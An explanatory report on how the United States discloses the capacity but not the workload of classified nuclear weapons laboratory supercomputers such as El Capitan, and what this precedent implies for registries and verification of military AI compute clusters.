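# Public disclosure of classified computing capacity: nuclear weapons laboratory supercomputers and the case of AI clusters

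## Public rankings, classified computers and declared capacity

The TOP500 is a public ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, published twice a year since 1993. El Capitan, a machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, is second in the November 2026 edition. TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten since June, when a Chinese computer named LineShine took first place. El Capitan simulates nuclear weapons for the US government. Its programs and data are secret, but its speed of 1.809 exaflops is public. An exaflop is a billion billion (10^18) arithmetic operations per second.

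Governments may face a similar choice over artificial intelligence. Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips or more, linked into one cluster. A government that wanted to limit or monitor a rival's military AI work would want to know how many such chips the rival had, but the rival would be very unlikely to agree to show what they were computing. The United States already publishes the capacity of a weapons computer (how much computing it can do) while withholding its workload (the programs it runs and the data they use). Whether this is a good precedent for AI depends on what the published figures are and who vouches for them.

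### Why the weapons laboratories simulate warheads

Lawrence Livermore is one of three laboratories that do scientific work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency within the US Department of Energy responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. The others are Los Alamos, in New Mexico, and Sandia, which has sites in New Mexico and California. Los Alamos and Livermore design the part of a warhead that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers most of the other parts, such as the arming and firing systems.

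Weapon designers could once settle disagreements about a warhead by exploding one underground in Nevada, but the last such test took place on 23 September 1992 (NNSA, *United States Marks 20 Years without Underground Nuclear Explosive Testing*, 2012). As the warheads age, the laboratories have to judge whether a weapon with old parts, or with replacements that were never fully tested, would still work. Since 1995 they have done this under the stockpile stewardship programme, which maintains the warheads through simulation and experiment instead of explosive tests. NNSA (2024) traces El Capitan to a companion programme, Advanced Simulation and Computing, which the government set up the same year to supply the weapons laboratories with software and machines.

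Computers do only part of this work. The laboratories also continuously inspect warhead components and carry out subcritical experiments in Nevada, which use nuclear material but stop short of a self-sustaining chain reaction. NTI's *How the U.S. Maintains Its Nuclear Arsenal*, by a former NNSA chief scientist, describes the yearly assessment for the president that draws on all of this work. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests* adds that the NNSA stays ready to conduct another underground nuclear test if the president orders one.

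That last provision came to seem more than a formality in the autumn of 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His meaning was unclear. *A Return to Nuclear Testing* (Lewis and Stein, 2025) notes that the Department of Energy does the testing and constantly conducts non-explosive tests. Some listeners thought the order referred to missiles and other delivery systems. Nothing public indicates that an explosive nuclear test has followed. On 30 September 2026, NNSA set off chemical explosives in a Nevada tunnel to improve American sensors' ability to detect other countries' muffled nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). For now, the laboratories still rely on simulation in place of explosive nuclear tests, and they buy some of the world's fastest computers to run it.

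These computers are classified because of the facility and network they run in, not because of their hardware. Livermore runs an open computing facility, with several zones for unclassified work of differing sensitivity, and a secure facility that the laboratory describes as "physically isolated" from the open one. The secure facility is on a classified network, which is used for secret work and cut off from public networks. The facility may hold information up to SECRET//RD. RD stands for Restricted Data, the legal category that covers the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons. Users need a Q clearance, the Department of Energy's clearance for such material, and get their first password in person or by post.

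Livermore's *New Account Setup*, a public page for prospective users, lists El Capitan as a secure machine and Tuolumne as an open one. Tuolumne is a smaller version of El Capitan, with the same processors and internal network. Apart from size, the two differ in which network they are connected to and what information they may hold.

### What a TOP500 entry contains

According to TOP500, the ranking began as an exercise for a small conference in Germany in June 1993. Entry is voluntary. Submitters give a machine's manufacturer, model, site, country, year of installation, number of processors, memory, type of customer and typical application, along with a benchmark result. TOP500 (2026) asks them to agree that the information is correct to the best of their knowledge. Its operator, Prometeus GmbH, may leave out a machine or remove it later without giving a reason. To check entries, TOP500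 compares different sources, draws a random sample of systems and asks whoever supplied the data to put it in direct contact with the site. It also reserves the right to verify results independently. These checks are reasonable for a ranking that nobody has much reason to cheat on, but they are weak by the standards of arms control.

Many machines never appear in the Top500. The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025) noted that some large sites, including the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, run the benchmark in their own acceptance tests but don't submit the results.

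The benchmark is High Performance Linpack, or HPL. It times how long a computer takes to solve a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, in 64-bit arithmetic, which carries about 16 decimal digits. The program factors the matrix of coefficients into two triangular matrices (LU factorisation), swapping rows as it goes to keep rounding errors small, and then solves the two easy triangular systems. This takes close to (2/3)*n*³ operations, so that

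speed = (2/3)*n*³ ÷ running time.

The formula gives a fair speed only if everyone does the same amount of arithmetic, so TOP500 bars Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices with fewer operations. It also bars solving the system at low precision and then refining the answer.

Frontier, an unclassified machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, solved a system of 24,837,120 equations for its HPL score, according to the full June 2026 list (Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2026). That takes about 1.02 × 10^22 operations, or a little over two hours at Frontier's speed of 1.353 exaflops. Because the coefficients come from a random number generator, a weapons laboratory can run HPL and publish the score without using any weapons code or data.

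The list gives two speeds for each machine. Rmax, which determines the ranking, is the highest speed the machine has reached on HPL. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, which TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* calls a "paper computation". It is the number of additions and multiplications the processors could complete per second, calculated from how many they can complete in each clock cycle. No program can exceed Rpeak, and real ones fall short because processors spend time waiting for data. Frontier's Rpeak is 2.056 exaflops, and its HPL run reached 66% of that. JUPITER, a German machine, reached 82%. TOP500 acknowledges that no other realistic application gets as close to a machine's peak as Linpack does, but defends using Linpack on the ground that every site can run it.

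The two speeds rest on different kinds of evidence, which matters for declarations. Rpeak is calculated from the chip model and the number of chips, so even a warehouse of unconnected parts would have one. Rmax has to be measured on a working machine, which takes time on nearly all of it.

The remaining fields give the number of processor cores, the power draw in kilowatts, and Nmax, the problem size at which the machine reached its best speed. Submitters may not intend to disclose a machine's memory, and the published entry has no field for it, but readers can calculate a minimum from Nmax. HPL has to hold the whole matrix in memory at 8 bytes per number, so Frontier's Nmax implies at least 4.9 petabytes (a petabyte is a million gigabytes).

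Submitters can omit information. The entry for Eagle, a Microsoft cluster ranked seventh, gives no power figure and lists its town as "None". El Capitan's entry includes both, but its only indication of the machine's use is the word "Research". The entries for Frontier and Tuolumne use the same word, and Tuolumne's also has the same site code and town as El Capitan's. A reader with only the list could tell that both Livermore machines belong to the NNSA, but not which one does classified work.

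HPL-MxP, another benchmark relevant to AI, is a variant of HPL that lets the computer factor the matrix quickly in low-precision arithmetic, which HPL forbids, and then correct the rough result step by step until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. *HPL-MxP Benchmark* (Dongarra and Luszczek, 2025) describes the method in detail. The score is still HPL's operation count, (2/3)*n*³, divided by the running time, so it is in effect the speed a machine would have needed to finish just as fast using only 64-bit arithmetic. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood, in *HPL MxP*, considers it a poor benchmark. In very large runs, the low-precision stage takes nearly all the time, so halving the precision roughly doubles the score for the same problem and the same final accuracy. When 8-bit entries began to appear, around November 2025, the benchmark's organisers set a minimum precision of 16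 bits.

Precision matters because simulations of physical systems mostly need 64-bit numbers, while machine learning, according to HPL-MxP's organisers, needs only 32 bits or fewer, and many chips process shorter numbers far faster. LineShine, which has no AI accelerators, beats El Capitan by more than 20% on HPL. But it reaches only 7.92 exaflops on HPL-MxP (TOP500, 2026), less than half the 16.7 exaflops Ferreira reported for El Capitan in *AMD-Powered El Capitan Supercomputer Rips 17.41 PetaFLOPS To Stay #1 Globally*.

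### Existence, location, capacity and workload

A state that owns a computer can separately reveal or hide four facts about it: that it exists, where it is, its capacity, and its workload. The United States reveals El Capitan's existence, location and capacity, but describes its workload only in general terms. Microsoft's entry for Eagle reveals the existence and capacity of a cluster, but gives its location only as the United States. A state could also publish its total national computing capacity without naming any machine, which would reveal capacity alone.

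Workload is the hardest of the four to label as disclosed or secret, because an owner can reveal part of it. Los Alamos moved a supercomputer named Venado to a classified network in 2025, and NNSA (2025) then announced that the machine was running OpenAI's reasoning models for national security research. The questions that weapons scientists put to the models and the data they supply are also part of the workload, but they stay on the classified network.

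Unlike the other three, location helps outsiders check a claimed capacity by comparing it with the size of the building and its power supply. If a state publishes a capacity with no address, other governments mostly have to take its word.

### The question for AI

Computing capacity also matters to AI policy. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, arguing that computing largely determines what an AI system can do, much as the quantity of fissile material influences a weapon's yield. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledges that the workloads on AI supercomputers matter a great deal to their users and may contain private or sensitive information. This concern is stronger for a defence ministry. Could a state declare the capacity of its military AI clusters while keeping their workloads secret,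 as the United States does with El Capitan?

The usual proposal is a registry, for which each participating state would send an international body a list of its AI clusters above an agreed size. The list would give each cluster's address, owner, power supply, and number and type of chips. Because chips differ, the registry would convert the counts into a common unit such as the H100-equivalent, the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. States would update their lists at fixed intervals, and inspectors would visit the sites to count the chips. Finding clusters that a state left off its list would be harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting suspect sites and searching satellite or aerial images, including infrared ones. The entry for a military cluster could have the same fields as a civilian one, with at most a word or two under workload, like El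 Capitan's "Research". Even a vague label might help inspectors. The same paper gives the example of a large AI company that claims to have spent $1 billion of computing on weather simulations, which would look odd. Draft treaties already exist, including *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which uses computing resources as a proxy for danger.

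A declaration is a formal statement by a state, to other states or to an international body, about what it has, and a state that makes a false one breaks an undertaking. A TOP500 entry is much weaker than a declaration. Livermore sends its figures to the operator of a ranking and owes no other government an explanation if it stops. The United States has never promised that the list includes all its weapons computers.

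Perhaps for this reason, the literature on AI agreements seems to contain no comparison between weapons-laboratory computers and AI clusters. The nearest published argument is in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The paper notes that nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities so that the International Atomic Energy Agency can inspect them, and that Washington and Moscow shared the locations of their nuclear weapon bases under the INF, START and New START treaties. States have also accepted inspectors and video cameras close to sensitive centrifuge designs, with a wide range of precautions. The paper concludes from this history that the secrecy problem was manageable in nuclear arms control.

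These declarations are backed by inspections, and in that respect they are a better model for an AI registry than TOP500 entries. But a missile base or an enrichment plant has one main purpose, which its location more or less reveals, whereas the same large computer, including an AI cluster, can both forecast the weather and simulate a warhead. No arms control treaty has counted the laboratories' computers, so anything the United States publishes about them is voluntary.

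## What the United States publishes about its weapons laboratory computers

Livermore publishes information about its computers in the TOP500 and keeps a public inventory of its classified machines. The Department of Energy publishes what it spends on computing there, and the manufacturers announce their sales.

### El Capitan's TOP500 entry

In the June 2026 list, Meuer and colleagues give El Capitan a measured speed (Rmax) of 1.809 exaflops, which is 64% of its theoretical peak (Rpeak) of 2.821 exaflops, and a power draw of 29.7 megawatts. The entry lists the machine as an HPE Cray EX255a with AMD MI300A chips, joined by a Slingshot-11 network. Each MI300A combines an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (the kind of chip that does most AI computing) in one package. The entry also gives the site as "DOE/NNSA/LLNL", the location as Livermore, California, the year of installation as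 2024, and the use as "Research".

Readers can calculate figures that the entry does not list. The benchmark solved 24,768,000 equations, which takes about 93 minutes at El Capitan's speed and needs at least 4.9 petabytes of memory. Readers can also calculate the number of chips from the core count, 11,340,000. Tuolumne, the smaller unclassified version, has 1,161,216 cores, and LLNL lists it as 1,152 nodes (a node is one computer within the cluster) with four chips each. That makes 252 cores per chip, so El Capitan's core count works out to exactly 45,000 chips.

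Livermore publishes the number of chips in El Capitan, so nobody has to calculate it, but its figures differ. Livermore's *Description of Facilities and Resources*, updated in March 2025, lists 43,808. *Reference Systems*, a specification on the laboratory's software site, lists 44,544, and the machine's own page, *El Capitan*, lists 46,080. The published peak speeds also vary, from 2.746 exaflops in the November 2024 TOP500 entry to 2.889 exaflops on the machine's page.

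These documents probably count different things, since a benchmark run can leave out nodes that are broken or reserved for other uses. Nothing suggests concealment, but the lowest and highest peak figures differ by about 143 petaflops (0.143 exaflops), more than the peak speed of Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship weapons computer. A registry of AI clusters would need a rule about which chips count, because without one an honest owner could misstate its capacity by the size of another supercomputer.

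El Capitan's TOP500 entry has changed once. The machine scored 1.742 exaflops in November 2024, before it moved to the classified network, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) gives the later, higher speed as a remeasurement. TOP500 also lists the compiler and mathematics library used for the 2024 run, details that help other engineers reproduce the score but reveal very little to a foreign intelligence service.

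Livermore has also submitted results on other benchmarks, including HPCG (High Performance Conjugate Gradient), which solves a system of equations in which most of the coefficients are zero. Processors spend most of an HPCG run waiting for data from memory, as they do in many physical simulations. El Capitan reached 17.41 petaflops on HPCG, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*. That is less than 1% of its HPL speed and lower than LineShine's 22.00 petaflops. Real programs tend to run at speeds between the two benchmark results, so the scores give outsiders only a very wide range for how fast El Capitan runs a weapons code.

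### The laboratory's own inventory

Livermore itself reveals which of its machines do classified work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* is a one-page table of 23 machines under two headings, "Unclassified Network" and "Classified Network". Ten machines come under the second:

| Classified machine | TOP500 rank | Peak speed (petaflops) |
|---|---|---|
| El Capitan | 1 | 2,746.4 |
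| Sierra | 14 | 125.6 |
| Bengal | 159 | 8.0 |
| Magma | 310 | 5.5 |
| Tenaya | 299 | 4.4 |
| Jade and Jadeita (one entry) | 413 | 3.3 |
| Mica | none | 0.46 |
| Tron | none | 0.43 |
| Pinot | none | 0.23 |
| Agate | none | 0.06 |

Together they have a peak of 2.894 exaflops, or 88.1% of the laboratory's total. (The cell for the classified total contains only a row of hash marks, because the spreadsheet column was too narrow for the number. The figure itself appears lower on the page.)

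Six of the ten machines have a TOP500 rank. The inventory also lists the other four, but they add only about 1.2 petaflops, or 0.04% of the classified total, while El Capitan alone accounts for 95%. Mica and the other three unranked machines were almost certainly too slow to make the TOP500, since Jade and Jadeita, with seven times Mica's peak speed, ranked only 413th. Their absence therefore probably has nothing to do with secrecy. The inventory's main addition is its two headings, which place El Capitan on the classified network and Tuolumne on the unclassified one.

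The document is undated, but Livermore probably compiled it in the winter of 2024–25. It gives El Capitan's figures from the November 2024 ranking, which a better measurement later replaced, and its grand total of 3.28 exaflops fits the "over 3.2 exaflops" in the March 2025 description of facilities.

This edition is on a test version of the laboratory's computing website, but Livermore almost certainly meant it to be public, because the main site has an earlier edition under the same report number. That edition, *Livermore Computing Systems Summary* (2017), lists eight classified machines with 25.6 of the laboratory's 37.7 petaflops, or 68%. Livermore's classified capacity grew more than a hundredfold between the two editions, and anyone could have followed the growth online. The main site also has a regularly updated table of machines, in which Livermore marks each machine's network zone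 and refers readers to the Systems Summary. By August 2026, Sierra and Agate were no longer in that table.

This practice goes back years. TOP500's *DOE/NNSA/LLNL* page shows at least one Livermore machine in every edition of the ranking from June 2005 to November 2024. These machines include Sequoia, which ranked first in June 2012 and which the 2017 inventory lists as being on the classified network.

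It is unclear whether the inventory is complete. Livermore's description of its facilities refers readers to the Systems Summary for "a complete list" of its more than 20 production machines. But a tutorial for new users, which Livermore describes as current to February 2026, includes a table with a classified machine called Vertex. Livermore installed Vertex in 2022, and it has 40 nodes with Nvidia chips and a peak speed of 1 petaflop. It is missing from both the inventory, which Livermore compiled years later, and the August 2026 table. Perhaps Livermore doesn't count it as a production machine. Vertex is far slower than El Capitan but more than twice as fast as Mica, which is listed.

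The inventory also omits Livermore's specialised AI hardware. The description of facilities mentions three systems from SambaNova and one from Cerebras, two companies that design AI processors, but the inventory lists none of them. It gives each machine's peak speed in teraflops (a teraflop is a thousandth of a petaflop) and marks its TOP500 rank, measures that suit simulation better than AI. A state that adapted such a list for an AI agreement could unintentionally leave out the machines that mattered most.

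The rows that do appear don't always match Livermore's other documents. Magma has 722 nodes in the inventory, 752 in the description of facilities and 772 in the current table. The average power demand column is either blank or "TBD" for every machine, although the TOP500 gives El Capitan's power draw to the nearest tenth of a kilowatt.

These documents show that Livermore discloses classified computers by name, year after year, but no number of them could show that it discloses all of its classified computers. An outsider can check the list only against other Livermore documents, which is how Vertex turned up. The inventory also covers only the machines of Livermore Computing, the laboratory's central computing division, so a classified computer run by another office would not appear in it.

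The other two weapons laboratories publish similar information, some of it vague. Los Alamos hosted Cielo, a machine for secure work at all three sites. The *Cielo Computational Environment Usage Model*, a public document from around 2012, describes the tools and procedures for the machine's classified users. In a report on its computing, Sandia National Laboratories named an 800-teraflop system called Dark Ghost, which it had bought "to address sensitive computing needs". "Sensitive" may or may not mean classified.

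### Prices and delivery dates

The rest of the record exists because Congress has to fund the machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues*, Congress authorises the NNSA's funding in the annual defence bill and appropriates the money in a separate energy and water bill. The agency has to justify its requests for both, and much of the justification is public.

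The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* (2026) gives detailed budgets for the weapons laboratories but little information about their computers. Its laboratory tables give Livermore $233.3 million for the Advanced Simulation and Computing programme, after $297.4 million and $238.2 million in the two preceding years. Over the same period, the wider category that contains this line, weapons research and engineering at Livermore, rises from $1.17 billion to $1.36 billion. A fall in computing spending while other weapons work grows is what one would expect once the laboratory has paid for a very large machine. But the computing line doesn't separate hardware from software, or El Capitan from anything else.

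In the weapons volume of the same request, the Department of Energy lists money that Congress provided for specific purposes, including $115 million "to accelerate nuclear national security missions through AI" and $400 million for the warhead of a sea-launched cruise missile. The list doesn't break the AI money down into chips, models and staff.

El Capitan's price comes from the trade publication insideHPC, which reported $600 million, about twice the largest of those three annual figures for computing at Livermore, and a peak speed of more than 2 exaflops. At the time of that report, the laboratory still expected delivery in 2023. The machine reached the TOP500 in November 2024, later and faster than announced. A foreign government would have known its rough size, supplier and purpose well before El Capitan ran any weapons simulations.

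Smaller machines go through the same cycle. Livermore's Lynx, a cluster of 952 nodes with Intel processors, entered production in June 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore* dates its first announcement to July 2025. Matt Leininger, a senior supercomputing strategist at the laboratory, told the outlet that Lynx would do some classified work and that his colleagues were also working out how to use AI on it. Two months after Lynx entered production, Livermore's own table of machines still did not list it, although the press had already covered it. Los Alamos has also announced its next classified computer, Mission, well before delivery.

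The government sometimes removes information from later editions of its public reports. The NNSA publishes an unclassified Stockpile Stewardship and Management Plan, which describes the warheads it intends to maintain and build over the long term. The 2022 edition gave rough delivery dates, in the mid to late 2030s, for three future warheads. Defense Daily's *Delivery Dates For Next Round of Nukes Get Hazier* reported that the agency replaced all three dates with "To Be Determined" in the next edition. The agency could make this change without asking anyone, though the uncertainty may have been genuine, since dates that far off are mostly guesses.

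### What stays secret

Livermore publicly states El Capitan's purpose. Its tutorial places the machine in a class of supercomputers for the largest calculations "critical to stockpile stewardship". The inventory lists the programme behind each machine, and El Capitan's only entry is Advanced Simulation and Computing, whereas Tuolumne also serves other users. HPE has been more explicit. *Hewlett Packard Enterprise*, a profile by Don't Bank on the Bomb, a campaign that tracks companies in the nuclear weapons business, quotes an HPE statement that the machine will help the laboratories "perform current and future stockpile modernization".

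In the annual report for fiscal 2025, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory states that El Capitan can run 3,000 three-dimensional problems at standard resolution in a day, or 170 at high resolution. That works out to 29 seconds of the whole machine's time for a standard problem and about eight and a half minutes for a high-resolution one. This is the most revealing published statement about the workload, but Livermore doesn't define standard resolution, so the reader doesn't know how many cells the program divides the warhead into, how many millionths of a second it simulates, or whether a "problem" covers a whole weapon or one part of it. The only published problem size is for the benchmark, which has nothing to do with weapons.

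Livermore also publishes El Capitan's scheduling rules. An ordinary job may use up to 4,150 of the 11,424 nodes set aside for such work, for at most 24 hours, and anyone who wants more has to apply for dedicated time. A second queue takes jobs of at least 4,096 nodes, and only one of the two queues runs at a time. An outsider can calculate from these limits that the largest routine job would perform roughly 9 × 10^22 operations at theoretical peak speed. Information about who is in the queue on a given day, and for which project, stays on the classified network.

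The codes, their input data and their results stay there too. Users have to log in from Livermore's classified network or from SecureNet, the Department of Energy's secure link between sites. Livermore's public user guide, *Using El Capitan Systems*, gives an address where users should email even unclassified draft results for review in connection with public release.

The government does name the warheads, and in the annual report Livermore describes its work on three of them. The W80-4 is for a new air-launched cruise missile, and the laboratory expects the first one off the production line in September 2027. The W87-1 is for the Sentinel ballistic missile, and Livermore calls it the first modern warhead in which every part will be newly made. The W80-5, for a sea-launched cruise missile, is still at the stage of comparing designs. Livermore also assessed three older weapons that year,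 the B83, the W80-1 and the W87-0, partly with high-resolution 3D analyses.

It is reasonable to guess that El Capitan spends much of its time on those six, but Livermore publishes no breakdown of machine time by warhead or by subject. Scientists from Los Alamos and Sandia also use the machine, and Los Alamos has its own warheads, including the future W93. Livermore lists fusion, materials research, nonproliferation and counterterrorism among El Capitan's other uses.

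An observer might still learn something from a change in the published record. If the W87-1 slipped by several years while El Capitan stayed just as busy, they might ask what else it was running. But Livermore doesn't publish how busy El Capitan is, and the only published figure for its power draw, the obvious substitute, comes from a benchmark. The building that houses Livermore's largest machines can supply 85 megawatts to its computers, almost three times what El Capitan drew in that benchmark. That figure gives only an upper limit on the computing done there.

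### Britain, France and Russia

Other nuclear states have published some of the same information. AWE, the Atomic Weapons Establishment, is responsible for Britain's warheads. In the June 2006 TOP500, its Cray machine ranked 31st, with 2,652 cores and a measured speed of 11.81 teraflops. In the June 2010 list, an AWE machine from a different manufacturer ranked 451st with 26.18 teraflops. It was more than twice as fast but ranked 420 places lower, which gives an idea of how quickly the field was moving. Both entries list the site only as "AWE", which is enough for readers who know the abbreviation to identify it.

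In November 2019 the vendor, Cray, announced that AWE had chosen one of its Shasta systems, to be named Vulcan, with an expected speed of more than 7 petaflops (Cray, 2019). Cray gave the exact processor model (AMD's EPYC 7542) and said the machine would play "an integral role in maintaining the U.K.'s nuclear deterrent", a kind of statement that TOP500 entries have no field for. AWE's head of high-performance computing added that computing underpinned the vast majority of its science programmes. The announcement did not describe codes or problem sizes, which the American laboratories do not disclose either.

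El Capitan and Tuolumne are the only computers in the top twenty of the June 2026 list that belong to a nuclear weapons laboratory. None of the twenty belongs to the CEA, the atomic energy commission that employs France's weapons designers, to VNIIEF, Russia's main design laboratory in the closed city of Sarov, or to Britain's AWE. These countries may still have large computers, because a laboratory can be missing from the list either because its machines are too slow or because it never submits results.

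## How El Capitan was measured before it moved to a classified network

Livermore published the first measurement of El Capitan's full speed in November 2024 and moved the machine to its classified network about four months later. The computer had not yet processed any secret data when the laboratory measured it, so there was no workload to protect.

The most detailed public account of the sequence is *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), a short document by two members of the project. In it, they had to show the weapons programme that the machine was ready for classified work. They wrote it after the move, and the laboratory released it publicly.

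### From delivery to the secure facility

The first compute blades (the trays of processors that slide into a supercomputer's racks) reached Livermore in March 2024 and the last in May. HPE, the manufacturer, installed them. System administrators got access in June, and some time later the first users got access through the CZ, one of Livermore's unclassified networks. The laboratory formally accepted the machine in October.

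Public measurement of El Capitan began with a single rack, before the installation was finished. Newswise's *LLNL debuts trio of systems on new Top500 list* (2024) describes three entries in the June 2024 ranking, in 46th, 47th and 48th place, each at 19.65 petaflops. One was a rack from El Capitan. The others came from two related unclassified systems, RZAdams and Tuolumne, and HPE had not yet delivered Tuolumne to Livermore.

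The full machine followed in November, when LLNL (2024) announced its first place on the TOP500 list, with a score of 1.742 exaflops. TOP500's entry for that run lists a problem size of 25,446,528 equations, which implies that the benchmark took about 105 minutes. The entry's core count works out to 43,808 chips, 98% of the 44,544 that Tom's Hardware's *AMD-powered El Capitan is now the world's fastest supercomputer* gave for the whole machine.

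Linpack was only one of many tests, and much less is public about the others. LeGendre and Bertsch list 14 items in the machine's acceptance suite, including programs for cosmology, molecular dynamics, climate and neural networks, and two that track particles moving through matter, which a weapons simulation also has to do. They give none of the results, and they don't mention Linpack, which produced the machine's one famous number.

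The milestone also required Livermore to run at least three unclassified programs from the weapons simulation programme. LeGendre and Bertsch chose these:

- Ares simulated a Rayleigh–Taylor instability, the fingers that grow where a light fluid pushes on a heavy one, in converging material. It divided the problem into 97.5 billion cells.
- Marbl simulated a different instability, which develops where two fluids slide past each other, in an experiment driven by a shock wave.
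- Miranda simulated a wind tunnel at high resolution, on 4,096 nodes.

The Ares result is a better guide to real performance than the Linpack score. On 2,048 El Capitan nodes, Ares did four times as much work as it had on 4,096 nodes of the older Sierra. Those 2,048 nodes have a peak speed of about 514 petaflops, also roughly four times Sierra's peak, so on this problem a program from the weapons laboratories gained about as much as the chips' theoretical speeds would predict. This is one result, chosen as a highlight, but it gives a foreign analyst a better idea of what El Capitan added than HPL or HPCG could. Livermore released it because the code and the problem were both unclassified.

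The document also has a chart of the jobs that users ran in early 2025, sorted by size. The data stop on 16 March, "before swing to SCF" (Livermore's secure computing facility). The laboratory completed the move that month, and the first classified users were at work by July, when LeGendre and Bertsch wrote their summary.

Some of El Capitan's best-known science probably dates from the open months. LLNL (2025) reports that a tsunami forecasting project that won the Gordon Bell Prize grew out of a conversation at the November 2024 supercomputing conference. The project's partners were at the University of Texas and the Scripps Institution of Oceanography. The laboratory doesn't give dates for the runs, but outside academics would have found it far easier to take part before March than after.

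### Sequoia, ASCI Red and Red Storm

Livermore had also measured Sequoia, an IBM machine deployed in early 2012, before moving it to classified work. Sequoia came first in the June 2012 ranking and second that November. In April 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) reported that the move was complete and that the 20-petaflop machine was now used exclusively for the weapons simulation programme.

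In between, researchers used Sequoia for unclassified science, which also helped them find bugs. Los Alamos simulated turbulence, Sandia studied the metal tantalum, and a Livermore team ran a laser fusion problem on all 1,572,864 cores. Another project modelled the electrical signals of the human heart. When Sequoia became classified, the heart project continued on Vulcan, a smaller unclassified version unrelated to the British weapons computer of the same name.

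About ten months passed between Sequoia's debut on the list and the announcement of its move, compared with four for El Capitan. In both cases the laboratory had practical reasons to run the machine in the open before moving it. A new supercomputer breaks often, and it is easier to fix when the manufacturer's engineers and outside scientists can work on it without clearances. Because this open period already existed, nobody needed to plan a public measurement for the sake of transparency.

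Sandia's ASCI Red, which Intel built in the 1990s, could switch between classified and unclassified networks instead of moving permanently to one. Its disks made switching difficult because, as Mattson and Henry explain in *An Overview of the Intel TFLOPS Supercomputer*, the Department of Energy prohibited any disk that had ever held classified data from being attached to an outside network. Intel therefore gave the machine two separate disk systems, one at each end, with a small block of nodes beside each and a large pool of compute nodes in the middle. Staff could disconnect either end by unplugging its cables at nearby "disconnect cabinets".

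In normal operation, Sandia kept one set of cables unplugged. When it disconnected the unclassified end, the middle of the machine did classified work, and the disconnected end still gave other users a computer of about 400 gigaflops, a little over a fifth of the total peak. To switch, the staff reconnected that end and disconnected the classified one, which moved the middle processors to the unclassified side but left the disks on their original sides.

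Intel measured ASCI Red at an even earlier stage than Livermore measured El Capitan. In December 1996, ASCI Red became the first computer to exceed a teraflop on Linpack, at 1.06 teraflops. Mattson and Henry note in *The ASCI Option Red Supercomputer* that the run used only 3,632 of the machine's more than 4,500 nodes. The machine was still in an Intel building in Beaverton, Oregon, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's ASCI Red, world's first teraflop supercomputer, is decommissioned*. After the full installation in New Mexico, Intel reran the benchmark and reached 1.34 teraflops.

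Sandia kept the switchable design for the next machine, Red Storm, which connected to both a classified and an unclassified network. Ballance, Noe and colleagues (2005) write in *Red Storm Infrastructure* that it had to function in ways that paralleled ASCI Red. The processing cabinets contained no hard drives. According to *RedStorm Rising*, staff could move part or all of the machine between classified and unclassified work with "the throw of a few switches".

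These designs matter for verification because they would allow repeated measurement. Sandia could have moved the processors to the unclassified side in any year, run Linpack in front of visitors and moved them back. At El Capitan, the only convenient time for visitors to watch such a test was before March 2025.

### Tuolumne, the unclassified sister

Tuolumne stayed on an unclassified network when El Capitan moved to a classified one. Besides the shared hardware, TOP500's entry for Tuolumne lists the same operating system, compiler and mathematics library as El Capitan's 2024 entry. Tuolumne has 4,608 chips, about a tenth as many as El Capitan, and scored 208.1 petaflops while drawing 3.4 megawatts. HPE (2025) describes it as dedicated to open science.

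Outside researchers can therefore study the classified machine's design by using Tuolumne. They can learn how fast the chips run different kinds of program, how well the network handles heavy traffic and which software the laboratory prefers, and they can publish what they find. The laboratory also needs the machines to be similar. Newswise reports that weapons laboratory teams used RZAdams, the other unclassified system related to El Capitan, to adapt and test some of the programs that would later run on the classified machine.

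An outsider could have roughly estimated El Capitan's speed from Tuolumne's, which was 45.2 teraflops per chip. Multiplying that by the 43,808 chips in El Capitan's 2024 run gives 1.98 exaflops, about 14% more than El Capitan achieved. An overestimate is to be expected, since large machines usually lose more time to communication and faulty parts than small ones. An error of that size would matter in a ranking but probably not in a treaty, where the parties would mostly want to know whether a state had one such machine or five.

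The estimate depends on the number of chips in El Capitan, though, which can't be learned from Tuolumne. Nor does Tuolumne reveal how El Capitan's time is divided between warheads, fusion and other work.

### The faster score of November 2025

Livermore measured El Capitan's speed before moving it to a classified network. TOP500's *June 2025* (2025), published three months after the move, still gave that speed as 1.742 exaflops, but the November 2025 list gave 1.809. If Livermore made the second measurement on the classified network, the public record no longer rests only on measurements made before the move.

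No public source seems to state when the run took place or on which network. TOP500's *El Capitan Retains #1 as JUPITER Becomes Europe's First Exascale System* calls it "a significant remeasurement". HPE mentions a 4% gain over earlier benchmarks. Livermore's articles give the new and old scores but no date for the run.

The gain certainly came from a new run rather than a correction on paper, because the problem was slightly smaller and the machine used 45,000 chips, 1,192 more than before. The extra chips account for most of the gain. Speed per chip rose only about 1%, which could easily come from better tuning.

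Tom's Hardware reported in November 2024 that the agency would do one more full-scale HPL run before El Capitan moved to a classified network. This is the best evidence for an early date for the 1.809 figure. If that run produced the figure, Livermore did the run between November 2024 and March 2025, while the machine was still on an unclassified network.

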